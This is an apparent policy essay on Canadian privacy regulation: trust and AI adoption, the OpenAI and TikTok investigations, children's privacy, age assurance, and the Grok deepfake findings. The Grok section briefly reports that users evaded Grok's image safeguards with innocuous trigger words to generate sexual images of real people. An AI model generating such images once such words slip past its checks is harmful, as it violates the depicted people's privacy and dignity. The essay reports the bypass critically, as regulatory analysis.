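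People also use services they don't trust. Only 12% of respondents trusted social media companies to protect their information, yet these companies have kept very large numbers of users. Trust in "Big Tech" fell from 39% in 2020 to 28% in 2025, while AI was spreading. Interviewers gave Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Google's parent company as examples, so the answers may not reflect how people felt about OpenAI.

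Surveys about AI itself show a similar gap. KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025) reports that 34% of Canadians are willing to trust AI and 79% are concerned about possible negative outcomes. But in the accompanying report (KPMG, 2025), 60% say they are seeing benefits from AI in their personal or professional lives. So at least a quarter of Canadians say they benefit from AI but aren't willing to trust it.

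Dufresne could reply that people who try AI are not getting its full value. Asking a chatbot for a recipe takes little trust, telling it about a diagnosis takes more, and letting it spend money takes more still. HRD's *Despite unease, Canadians letting AI make decisions* (2026) cites a study by the consultancy EY in which only 13% of Canadians had, in the previous six months, used AI that acts without human intervention. That fits his argument, although the technology is so new that many people may not have had a reason to use it.

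He could also say that people use services they distrust because they have given up on privacy. In May 2026 he quoted a report from a youth assembly on AI, in which several participants aged 17 to 23 said they had "given up on data privacy" by age 14. That would explain why use can rise while trust falls. It would also mean that companies can keep users without earning their trust, which would weaken the business case for privacy.

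International comparisons are more consistent with Dufresne's claim that trust enables innovation. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 47 countries, and Canada ranked 42nd in trust in AI and 44th in AI literacy, according to *AI*, an article in the human resources magazine HRD. Canadian businesses have also been slow to adopt AI. Dufresne often quotes the AI minister, Evan Solomon: "adoption moves at the speed of trust". But people who know little about AI may both distrust it and find little use for it, so the ranking cannot show that distrust slows adoption.

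A further difficulty with the first step of the argument, from safeguards to trust, is that safeguards cannot reassure people who don't know about them. KPMG found that 92% of Canadians were unaware of any law that applies to AI, although privacy law already does. Half of the respondents to the OPC's 2025 survey had never heard of the Privacy Commissioner. Dufresne therefore has a good reason to publicize privacy protections in his speeches, since even a stronger law would not reassure people who hadn't heard of it.

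Dufresne seems to have softened his account of how much trust matters. In 2025 he twice said that trust in how organizations handle data was becoming "a deciding factor" in how people deal with businesses and technology. In Victoria, and again in July 2026, he called it "an important factor", which fits the evidence better.

### Why businesses hold back

Dufresne also says that companies have to trust AI before they will adopt it, and that clearer law would help. In his May 2026 keynote, he noted that only 16% of businesses in the OPC's latest survey used AI. He said this made sense given a PwC Canada survey in which 61% of businesses called unclear or changing legal requirements a major challenge to implementing AI.

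The two surveys covered very different groups. Interviewers for the OPC's *2025-2026 Survey of Canadian businesses on privacy-related issues* (2026) phoned 800 companies, many of them small, that sell to consumers and collect their personal information. PwC Canada surveyed 220 senior decision makers responsible for AI governance, such as chief AI officers and chief risk officers. An organization with a chief AI officer has usually already decided to use AI, so its worries about regulation do little to explain why a restaurant or a dental practice hasn't.

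The OPC does not report why the other companies didn't use AI, but there is little sign in its other findings that privacy law was stopping them. Of the companies that had taken steps to comply with privacy law, 58% found compliance very easy and 5% very difficult. When interviewers asked companies to choose between pairs of resources, guidance on AI and other emerging technologies was the least popular of 11 options, behind step-by-step compliance guides, staff training and templates. The share of companies using AI was 6% in the previous survey, but the OPC has since narrowed the survey to businesses that handle customers' data, which may explain some of the increase.

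PwC's 61% figure is better evidence about large organizations. A bank that doesn't know whether regulators will accept its lending model has a reason to wait. But the figure supports clear law in general rather than strong privacy law, because a clear rule that let the bank do whatever it liked with customers' data would also give it certainty.

PwC Canada's *Canadian organizations facing critical readiness gap in trusted AI adoption* (2026) also reports that 65% of leaders named a group of top barriers that included unclear ownership, difficulty tracking existing AI systems, and fears that responsible AI would slow innovation. IAPP's *In AI We Trust* (2026), a set of slides from a session at the symposium where Dufresne gave his May keynote, lists much the same barriers and adds that regulatory uncertainty "compounds the problem". If so, clearer law would help, but many companies would still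 need convincing that privacy and innovation are not at odds.

When the OPC published its business survey, Dufresne said in an OPC news release that organizations that prioritize privacy "enjoy greater consumer trust". The survey could not have shown this, because interviewers spoke to companies, not their customers.

### ChatGPT succeeded anyway

ChatGPT is the obvious counterexample to the claim that innovation depends on privacy. On 6 May 2026 the OPC and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the findings of their joint investigation into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026), Dufresne said that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT "without having fully addressed known privacy issues".

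According to the OPC's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible sources, including social media and discussion forums where people write about their health and politics.

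OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent. The OPC and the British Columbia and Alberta regulators disagreed, because some of the information was sensitive and people who posted it could not reasonably have expected a company to train AI on it. They also found that OpenAI should have asked users for express consent before training on their chats. OpenAI had not tested the general accuracy of ChatGPT's output about individuals, and it released the models before finalizing a policy on how long to keep personal information. All four regulators found that OpenAI did not give people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their information.

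The overview quotes an OpenAI co-founder on the decision to launch ChatGPT. The company's biggest concern was that the model made things up, but it went ahead because other language models were already available and ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual and safe than they were. In a competitive market, a company may only have to be a little better than its rivals, however low their standards are.

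OpenAI generally disagreed with the findings and said it complied with the law in most respects. By then, however, it had retired both models and begun using a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It had also adopted formal retention policies and given ChatGPT a web search feature that lets users check its sources. It made further commitments, with deadlines that ran to November 2026:

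- Within three months, warn people who use ChatGPT without signing in that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them.
- Within six months, make data exports easier to understand, and confirm that it has controls to keep retired datasets out of active model development.
- Within six months, test a safeguard that stops ChatGPT from giving out the names and birth dates of public figures' children and other relatives who are minors.
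- Send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met every commitment.

OpenAI spokesperson Shane Bauer said the company cares "very deeply about protecting our users' privacy", according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026).

Dufresne found the complaint well founded and conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because their laws are more specific about consent and OpenAI could not obtain consent for the data it had scraped. Quebec left consent and retention unresolved.

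The findings came three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, when the models in question were already gone and the product was a household name. Poor privacy practices had not kept users away. The OPC considered the matter conditionally resolved partly because the public now knows more about AI, which has changed people's reasonable expectations about training data. ChatGPT did much to change those expectations, so a company that moves first without proper consent may find its practices easier to justify later.

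Dufresne can fairly answer that most users didn't know about these problems. They trusted a product that did not deserve their trust, which is a good reason to have a regulator. He can also say that ChatGPT would be more valuable if people felt safe telling it more. Testing that would require finding out whether people used it more, or for more sensitive things, after OpenAI started filtering its training data. The regulators did not look into this.

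OpenAI's filter, which removed a large amount of personal information from the training data, is better evidence for Dufresne's slogan. OpenAI used it throughout the development of its newer models, and the models continued to improve. The filtering did not stop the company from innovating, regardless of its effect on users' trust.

### When privacy rules cost something

Europe provides a broader test of whether privacy rules help innovation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the regulation led about a third of the apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

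If privacy rules increased trust enough to offset the cost of compliance, developers should have had more reason to launch apps. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been making money from data they should never have collected, and the study did not measure the value of the privacy people gained. Mobile apps are also a different business from AI models. But such a large fall in new apps is hard to reconcile with the idea that privacy and innovation rarely conflict. The cost of compliance is hardest for small developers to bear, while a company the size of OpenAI can absorb it.

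The OPC's surveys offer weak evidence of the same trade-off within Canada. Quebec has its own private-sector privacy law, which is stricter than PIPEDA in some respects, such as requiring companies to set their products to the most private option by default. In 2025, 49% of Quebecers felt that businesses respected their privacy rights, compared with 35% of British Columbians. But only 43% of Quebec companies found it very easy to comply with privacy law, compared with 58% nationally, and businesses there were less likely to use AI than those in Ontario or the west. This is what one would expect if strong rules increased trust without increasing adoption, but it proves little because the provinces differ in many other ways.

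Dufresne's best example of privacy and innovation working together comes from health research. In July 2026, he presented a Global Privacy Assembly award to the Electronic Health Information Laboratory, part of the research institute of CHEO, a children's hospital in Ottawa. The laboratory develops privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers use health data while protecting patients' privacy. In *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), Dufresne said that hospitals, researchers and companies around the world use the laboratory's tools, including for AI development, and called it "an excellent demonstration" that privacy and innovation are not a zero-sum game.

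He gave no figures on how much research the tools had made possible, but the example is convincing because it doesn't depend on what the public thinks. A hospital that cannot share identifiable records may be able to share a protected version, which lets researchers do a study they otherwise could not. The protected version is usually less useful, since hiding identities tends to remove detail, and patients with rare diseases are especially hard to disguise. But the safeguard still enables innovation directly by giving researchers access to data, even if no patient hears about it.

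## Children's privacy and deepfakes

Dufresne defends children's privacy on grounds other than the business case, which relies on customers who can compare products and stop using those that handle data carelessly. Children can rarely do either. When he released the TikTok findings in September 2025, he said that young people may be less aware of privacy risks and susceptible to techniques that hold their attention, draw information out of them or influence what they buy. A ten-year-old who posts her name, school and photos can hardly picture an employer finding them 15 years later, so her clicking "I agree" means little. Asking her parents instead is only a partial solution, because most adults find privacy policies difficult too.

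Dufresne therefore wants companies to design for the best interests of the child, a standard from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. A game developer, for example, would be responsible for considering in advance whether letting strangers message players is good for the children who play, and could not defend the feature by pointing out that the children had agreed to it.

The standard is vague, though, and what serves one child may harm another. A 15-year-old with questions about her sexuality may need privacy from her parents as well as from advertisers, while a six-year-old needs her parents' help. The OPC says protection should change with a child's "evolving capacity", which leaves companies to judge how much their users can understand.

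### What regulators found

Some of Dufresne's evidence comes from sweeps, in which privacy regulators from many countries check websites and apps for the same problems. In 2024 they checked more than 1,000, and the OPC and its counterparts in British Columbia and Alberta looked at 67 aimed at children. Dufresne reported in Victoria that the children's services were more likely than those for the general public to use emotive language or nagging to steer users towards less private choices. An example would be a cartoon animal that cries when a child tries to delete her account. Such tactics undermine consent even when the child understands the choice.

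In March 2026 Dufresne released the results of another sweep, this time of websites and apps that children use. Promislow, Poirier and colleagues (2026) point to gaps in age checks, safeguards and transparency in *Global Privacy Sweep Highlights Growing Expectations for Children's Privacy Online*. Dufresne said that some risks may have increased over ten years because more services required personal information for access and more shared it with third parties. His caution was justified, because children use different services from those of a decade ago, and the change could reflect where they spend their time as much as how any one company behaves. Sweeps also show how services work but don't measure whether children come to harm.

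The TikTok investigation is stronger evidence because the regulators could question staff and obtain internal figures. According to the OPC's *Joint investigation of TikTok Pte. Ltd* (2025), the company barred children under 13, or under 14 in Quebec, but a child could sign up by entering a false date of birth. TikTok removed 412,241 Canadian accounts in 2021 and 579,306 in 2023 because their owners were probably under 13. It attributed the increase to more users and better detection.

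Dufresne's claim that hundreds of thousands of under-age Canadians use TikTok each year is based on these account removals. They may count a child more than once, because one child can open several accounts, but they leave out every child TikTok missed. Children were easy to miss because moderators relied on user reports and a search for phrases such as "I am in grade 3". In the last quarter of 2023, user reports led to about 129,000 removals and the keyword search to about 25,000. Among Canadian users, 73.5% posted no videos and 59.2% wrote no comments, and a child who only watched videos was hard to detect by these methods. TikTok still recorded what she watched and used it to choose her videos and advertisements.

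Dufresne often adds that TikTok had more sophisticated tools for commerce than for keeping children out. It used three models to estimate ages for purposes such as recommending videos and targeting advertising, but used none of them to enforce its minimum age. None of the three could separate a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, which weakens the comparison a little. One put everyone from four to 15 in a single group, another grouped all accounts under 16, and the advertising model started at 13. Staff told the regulators that the company could not directly reuse the tools for other purposes. However, one of them said that, to their knowledge, TikTok had never considered building a similar tool to find under-age users on the main platform, which supports Dufresne's broader complaint about where the company put its effort.

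TikTok argued that it had collected children's data inadvertently. The regulators replied that TikTok had no legitimate need for the data, because its own rules barred these users, and that consent could not make the practice appropriate. PIPEDA's limit on the purposes for which companies may collect data therefore protects young children more than consent does.

TikTok generally disagreed with the findings but agreed to introduce three new age checks and to write a plain-language privacy summary for teenagers. It also agreed to stop advertisers from targeting anyone under 18, except by generic categories such as language and approximate location. It had to complete most of the work within six months and send the regulators monthly updates.

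### The Children's Privacy Code and Bill C-36

On 20 October 2026, Dufresne published general rules for other companies in the OPC's *Children's privacy code* (2026), which interprets PIPEDA for services that collect children's information. The code's seven expectations vary in strength. Organizations "must" obtain meaningful consent suited to the child's capacity and collect only what the service directly needs, both of which PIPEDA already requires. They "should" choose the most private settings by default, explain their practices in language suited to the child's age, let children correct and delete their information, and avoid profiling them. The OPC only "encourages" the privacy impact assessments that Dufresne wants Parliament to require.

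Under the Code, a drawing app for eight-year-olds would start with profiles private and location tracking off. It would ask separately about each optional use of a child's information and would not nag a child who refused, because the Code also prohibits deceptive design. These are clear instructions for developers. The OPC can cite them when it investigates a developer who doesn't follow them, but it cannot enforce them.

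Dufresne also set up a Youth Council of seven students aged 14 to 17, who advised on the Code and are helping with a child-friendly version. They told him that teachers and schools were using AI to write letters of recommendation without protecting students' privacy, a problem that an investigation of social media would not have uncovered. Seven teenagers cannot represent all Canadian children, and they are all older than the children TikTok was supposed to exclude. The OPC also drew on other young people through focus groups and a youth summit in November 2025, according to its news release *Privacy Commissioner of Canada launches new age assurance guidance to support organizations* (2026).

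Bill C-36 would give some of this a firmer legal basis. Its definition of "sensitive" information includes a child's personal information, as the law firm WeirFoulds explains in *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*. Bill C-27 would already have treated minors' information as sensitive, but DLA Piper (2026) thinks Bill C-36 goes further because the commissioner would have to consider children's best interests when exercising powers.

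That duty is weaker than it sounds, because the regulator would also have to weigh other factors, including trade obligations, economic growth, competition and innovation, according to Gowling WLG. If a popular learning app made money by profiling its pupils, the regulator would have to consider both the pupils' interests and the company's contribution to the economy, and the list does not give the pupils' interests priority. Dufresne's own Code is stricter where profiling informs automated decisions about children, whose best interests should then be the primary consideration.

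### Age assurance

TikTok's promise of better age checks creates another privacy problem, because a platform can't find its 12-year-olds without checking other users too. TikTok had 14 million monthly users in Canada in November 2024. If it scanned all their faces, it would collect biometric information from millions of adults to remove a much smaller number of children. The same regulators had just criticized it for failing to explain how it analyzed faces and voices.

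Opponents of age checks object that adults would have to hand over identity documents or face scans to read lawful material, and that companies could leak the data or use it to track them. Dufresne's office concedes much of this. Its May 2026 guidance for websites, *Assessing whether and how to use age assurance*, warns of breaches, profiling and heavier data collection from disadvantaged groups. It adds that people who are old enough to use a service may still avoid it. For instance, an adult might stay away from a sexual health site that asked for her passport.

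Dufresne's answer is to limit both the number of checks and the data behind each one. Before it checks anyone's age, a service should work through three steps:

1. Establish that the law requires an age limit, or that the service could harm children and that more than a trivial number are likely to use it.
2. Look for another way to prevent the harm. A site with targeted advertising could turn it off for anyone who indicates that they are a child, without checking everybody else.
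3. If a check is still necessary, match it to the risk. A pornography site might justify an identity document or a facial age estimate. Where the risk is modest, the service should collect less, even if some children get through.

The service must not use the result for advertising or to link a person's visits, and it must offer an appeal to anyone it wrongly turns away. The OPC published separate guidance for the developers of these systems.

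The most promising idea in the guidance is to switch risky features off for everyone and ask for proof of age only from people who want to turn them on. A video service could switch profiling off by default, which would protect children without requiring them to prove their age. This removes much of the conflict between protecting children and collecting less data, though at some cost to companies that profit from profiling adults.

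It doesn't help when the whole service is unsuitable for children. In that case, the most reliable age checks tend to require the most sensitive data, and users have to trust a provider to delete it. The OPC also gives no number for a "non-trivial" proportion of children, so a company that wants to avoid checks can argue that its own proportion is trivial. People who put child safety first can make the opposite objection, that the OPC knowingly accepts weaker checks for some harms.

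Parliament may soon decide whether many services need age checks. Canada is moving towards making them mandatory for pornography, social media and possibly chatbots, according to Biometric Update's *Canada regulator backs privacy-preserving age assurance*. Bill C-34 includes a ban on social media for children, as Global News reported in *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*. If that became law, platforms would no longer have to show that an age limit was necessary, and Dufresne's guidance would mainly influence how they enforced the limit. A ban would also be in tension with his Code, which aims to let children take part in digital life safely rather than exclude them.

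On 1 December 2026, Dufresne told members of Parliament that C-34 and a separate Senate bill on under-age access to pornography could coexist (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*). Collins had reported in May that Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne, who is behind the Senate bill, hoped the new guidance would settle criticism of her bill. Good safeguards could address fears about leaks and tracking, but they cannot satisfy people who think adults should be able to view lawful material without proving their age.

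### Why a deepfake counts as personal information

Consent protects the victims of sexual deepfakes even less than it protects children, because nobody asks the victims for it. For example, a stranger can tell a chatbot to make a nude image from a holiday photo a woman has posted, and she may learn of the image only when someone sends it to her.

A deepfake may show a body that doesn't belong to the person depicted, so it is not obvious that it contains information about her. PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". In its findings on the chatbot Grok, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the OPC concluded that a deepfake is personal information because it appears to be about a specific person, even though it is false. This reading is sensible because a credit file that wrongly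 records a bankruptcy is still about the person it names, and the error can make it more harmful to her.

The OPC had earlier found that pornography sites need rigorous measures to ensure that everyone in a user's upload has agreed to appear. Its part of the September 2025 joint paper on synthetic media focused on how deepfakes use personal information to copy someone accurately. Dufresne gave the subject much more attention in his speeches after Grok made it urgent.

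### The Grok investigation

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. The OPC had been investigating X since February 2025, after a complaint about its use of personal information to train AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026).

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that let users edit images on X, including other people's. Some users soon found that innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss" got past the safeguards and produced sexual images of real people. The companies said they became aware of the problem on 28 December, but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions. On 15 January 2026, Dufresne expanded his investigation of X to cover the deepfakes and opened another into xAI, as the OPC announced in *Privacy Commissioner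 of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026).

News organizations estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualized images by 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. By early March, X had removed only 126 posts in response to reports from Canadian users, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images from its separate Grok app. The OPC took no position on the total number of images, and its legal conclusions did not depend on it.

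While the investigation was under way, Dufresne looked for support abroad. In February, 61 members of the Global Privacy Assembly, from jurisdictions with more than 2.1 billion people in total, signed a joint statement on AI-generated imagery. It called for robust safeguards against the misuse of personal information, openness about what a system can do and what uses are acceptable, and attention to the risks to children. In Venice in April, Dufresne said his investigation would examine whether the use of personal information to make explicit deepfakes had stopped. The statement is not binding, but it gives companies that operate worldwide less reason to expect privacy regulators elsewhere to see the problem differently.

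Dufresne published the findings on 11 June 2026, less than five months after he opened the case, while the TikTok investigation had taken more than two and a half years. He found that the companies had violated PIPEDA in two ways. They had not obtained valid consent from the people in the images, and they had offered a tool that could make sexual deepfakes without checking consent, which a reasonable person would not consider appropriate.

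The companies replied that users were responsible because they chose the photos and wrote the prompts. They also argued that people used the tool for personal and artistic purposes, so PIPEDA did not require the companies to obtain consent. The OPC rejected both points because X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of their business. It accepted that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on a general-purpose service, and concluded that the companies should therefore have prevented the images altogether.

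The privacy impact assessments by xAI and X are awkward for Dufresne, who recommends such assessments as a remedy. xAI had completed one and foreseen that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It still rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes a "low" risk, and it did not separately assess the Grok account that posted images publicly on X. X updated its own assessment only in March 2026. Requiring an assessment would not have helped much here, since both companies had already written one. They needed an outside reviewer with the power to reject a poor assessment before launch.

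The OPC made five recommendations, and the companies refused the most urgent.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Suspend the image tool, Grok Imagine, until the companies can show that its safeguards work | Refused as unwarranted |
| Within six months, adopt a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products | Agreed, but said they already had one and were refining it |
| Commission an independent audit of the safeguards every year until the problem is resolved | Agreed |
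| Within six months, show that they regularly look for sexual deepfakes that evade the safeguards | Agreed |
| Within three months, report on clearer warnings and better risk assessments | Agreed |

X and xAI disagreed with the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They had improved the detection of requests to remove clothing, restricted image generation for non-paying users, and promised quarterly reports with evidence. X said its early changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The OPC pointed out that X had not given a baseline for that figure and that users could still make the images. It considered the complaint well founded and unresolved. The companies' six-month deadlines fall in December 2026.

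In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Dufresne called the commitments encouraging but said the companies should have had the safeguards from the start. The OPC's news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), stressed that he had no power to order them. The refusal to suspend Grok Imagine is his clearest example of why that power matters. The promised quarterly reports help someone whose photo is on X today much less than a suspension would.

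### What privacy law catches and misses

Treating a deepfake as a privacy violation puts the responsibility on the company that provides the tool. Prosecutors in a criminal case have to identify the person who broke the law, often an anonymous user in another country, but Dufresne could challenge the product's design without identifying any users. Samra makes the same point about AI developers, who may have to answer for harmful uses they could have foreseen.

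Privacy law also covers making an image, even if nobody shares it. By June, Canada was moving to criminalize sharing these deepfakes, according to *Grok's sexualized deepfakes violate Canada's privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026). An offence limited to sharing would not cover a man who makes sexual images of a colleague in the Grok app and keeps them to himself, but the OPC's findings apply to the company whose app made them.

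PIPEDA does not apply to the man, because it exempts people who handle information for purely personal purposes. It would also be harder to use against a developer who releases a model for others to run on their own computers. The OPC held X and xAI responsible partly because they hosted the tool and received the prompts, and such a developer does neither.

Privacy law also has a gap for fictional people. A realistic sexual image of a child who doesn't exist contains nobody's personal information unless it resembles a real child, though Canadian criminal law can still treat it as child sexual abuse material. When the child is real, "without consent" doesn't adequately describe the wrong, because no child could give valid consent. The OPC's second finding, that the purpose itself was inappropriate, fits these cases much better.

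An online-safety law can require a platform to deal with an image because it is harmful, regardless of who it shows. Dufresne welcomed Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, the day after the government introduced it. The bill would impose new duties on social media and AI chatbot services, but Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had no timeline for setting up the regulator that would enforce them.
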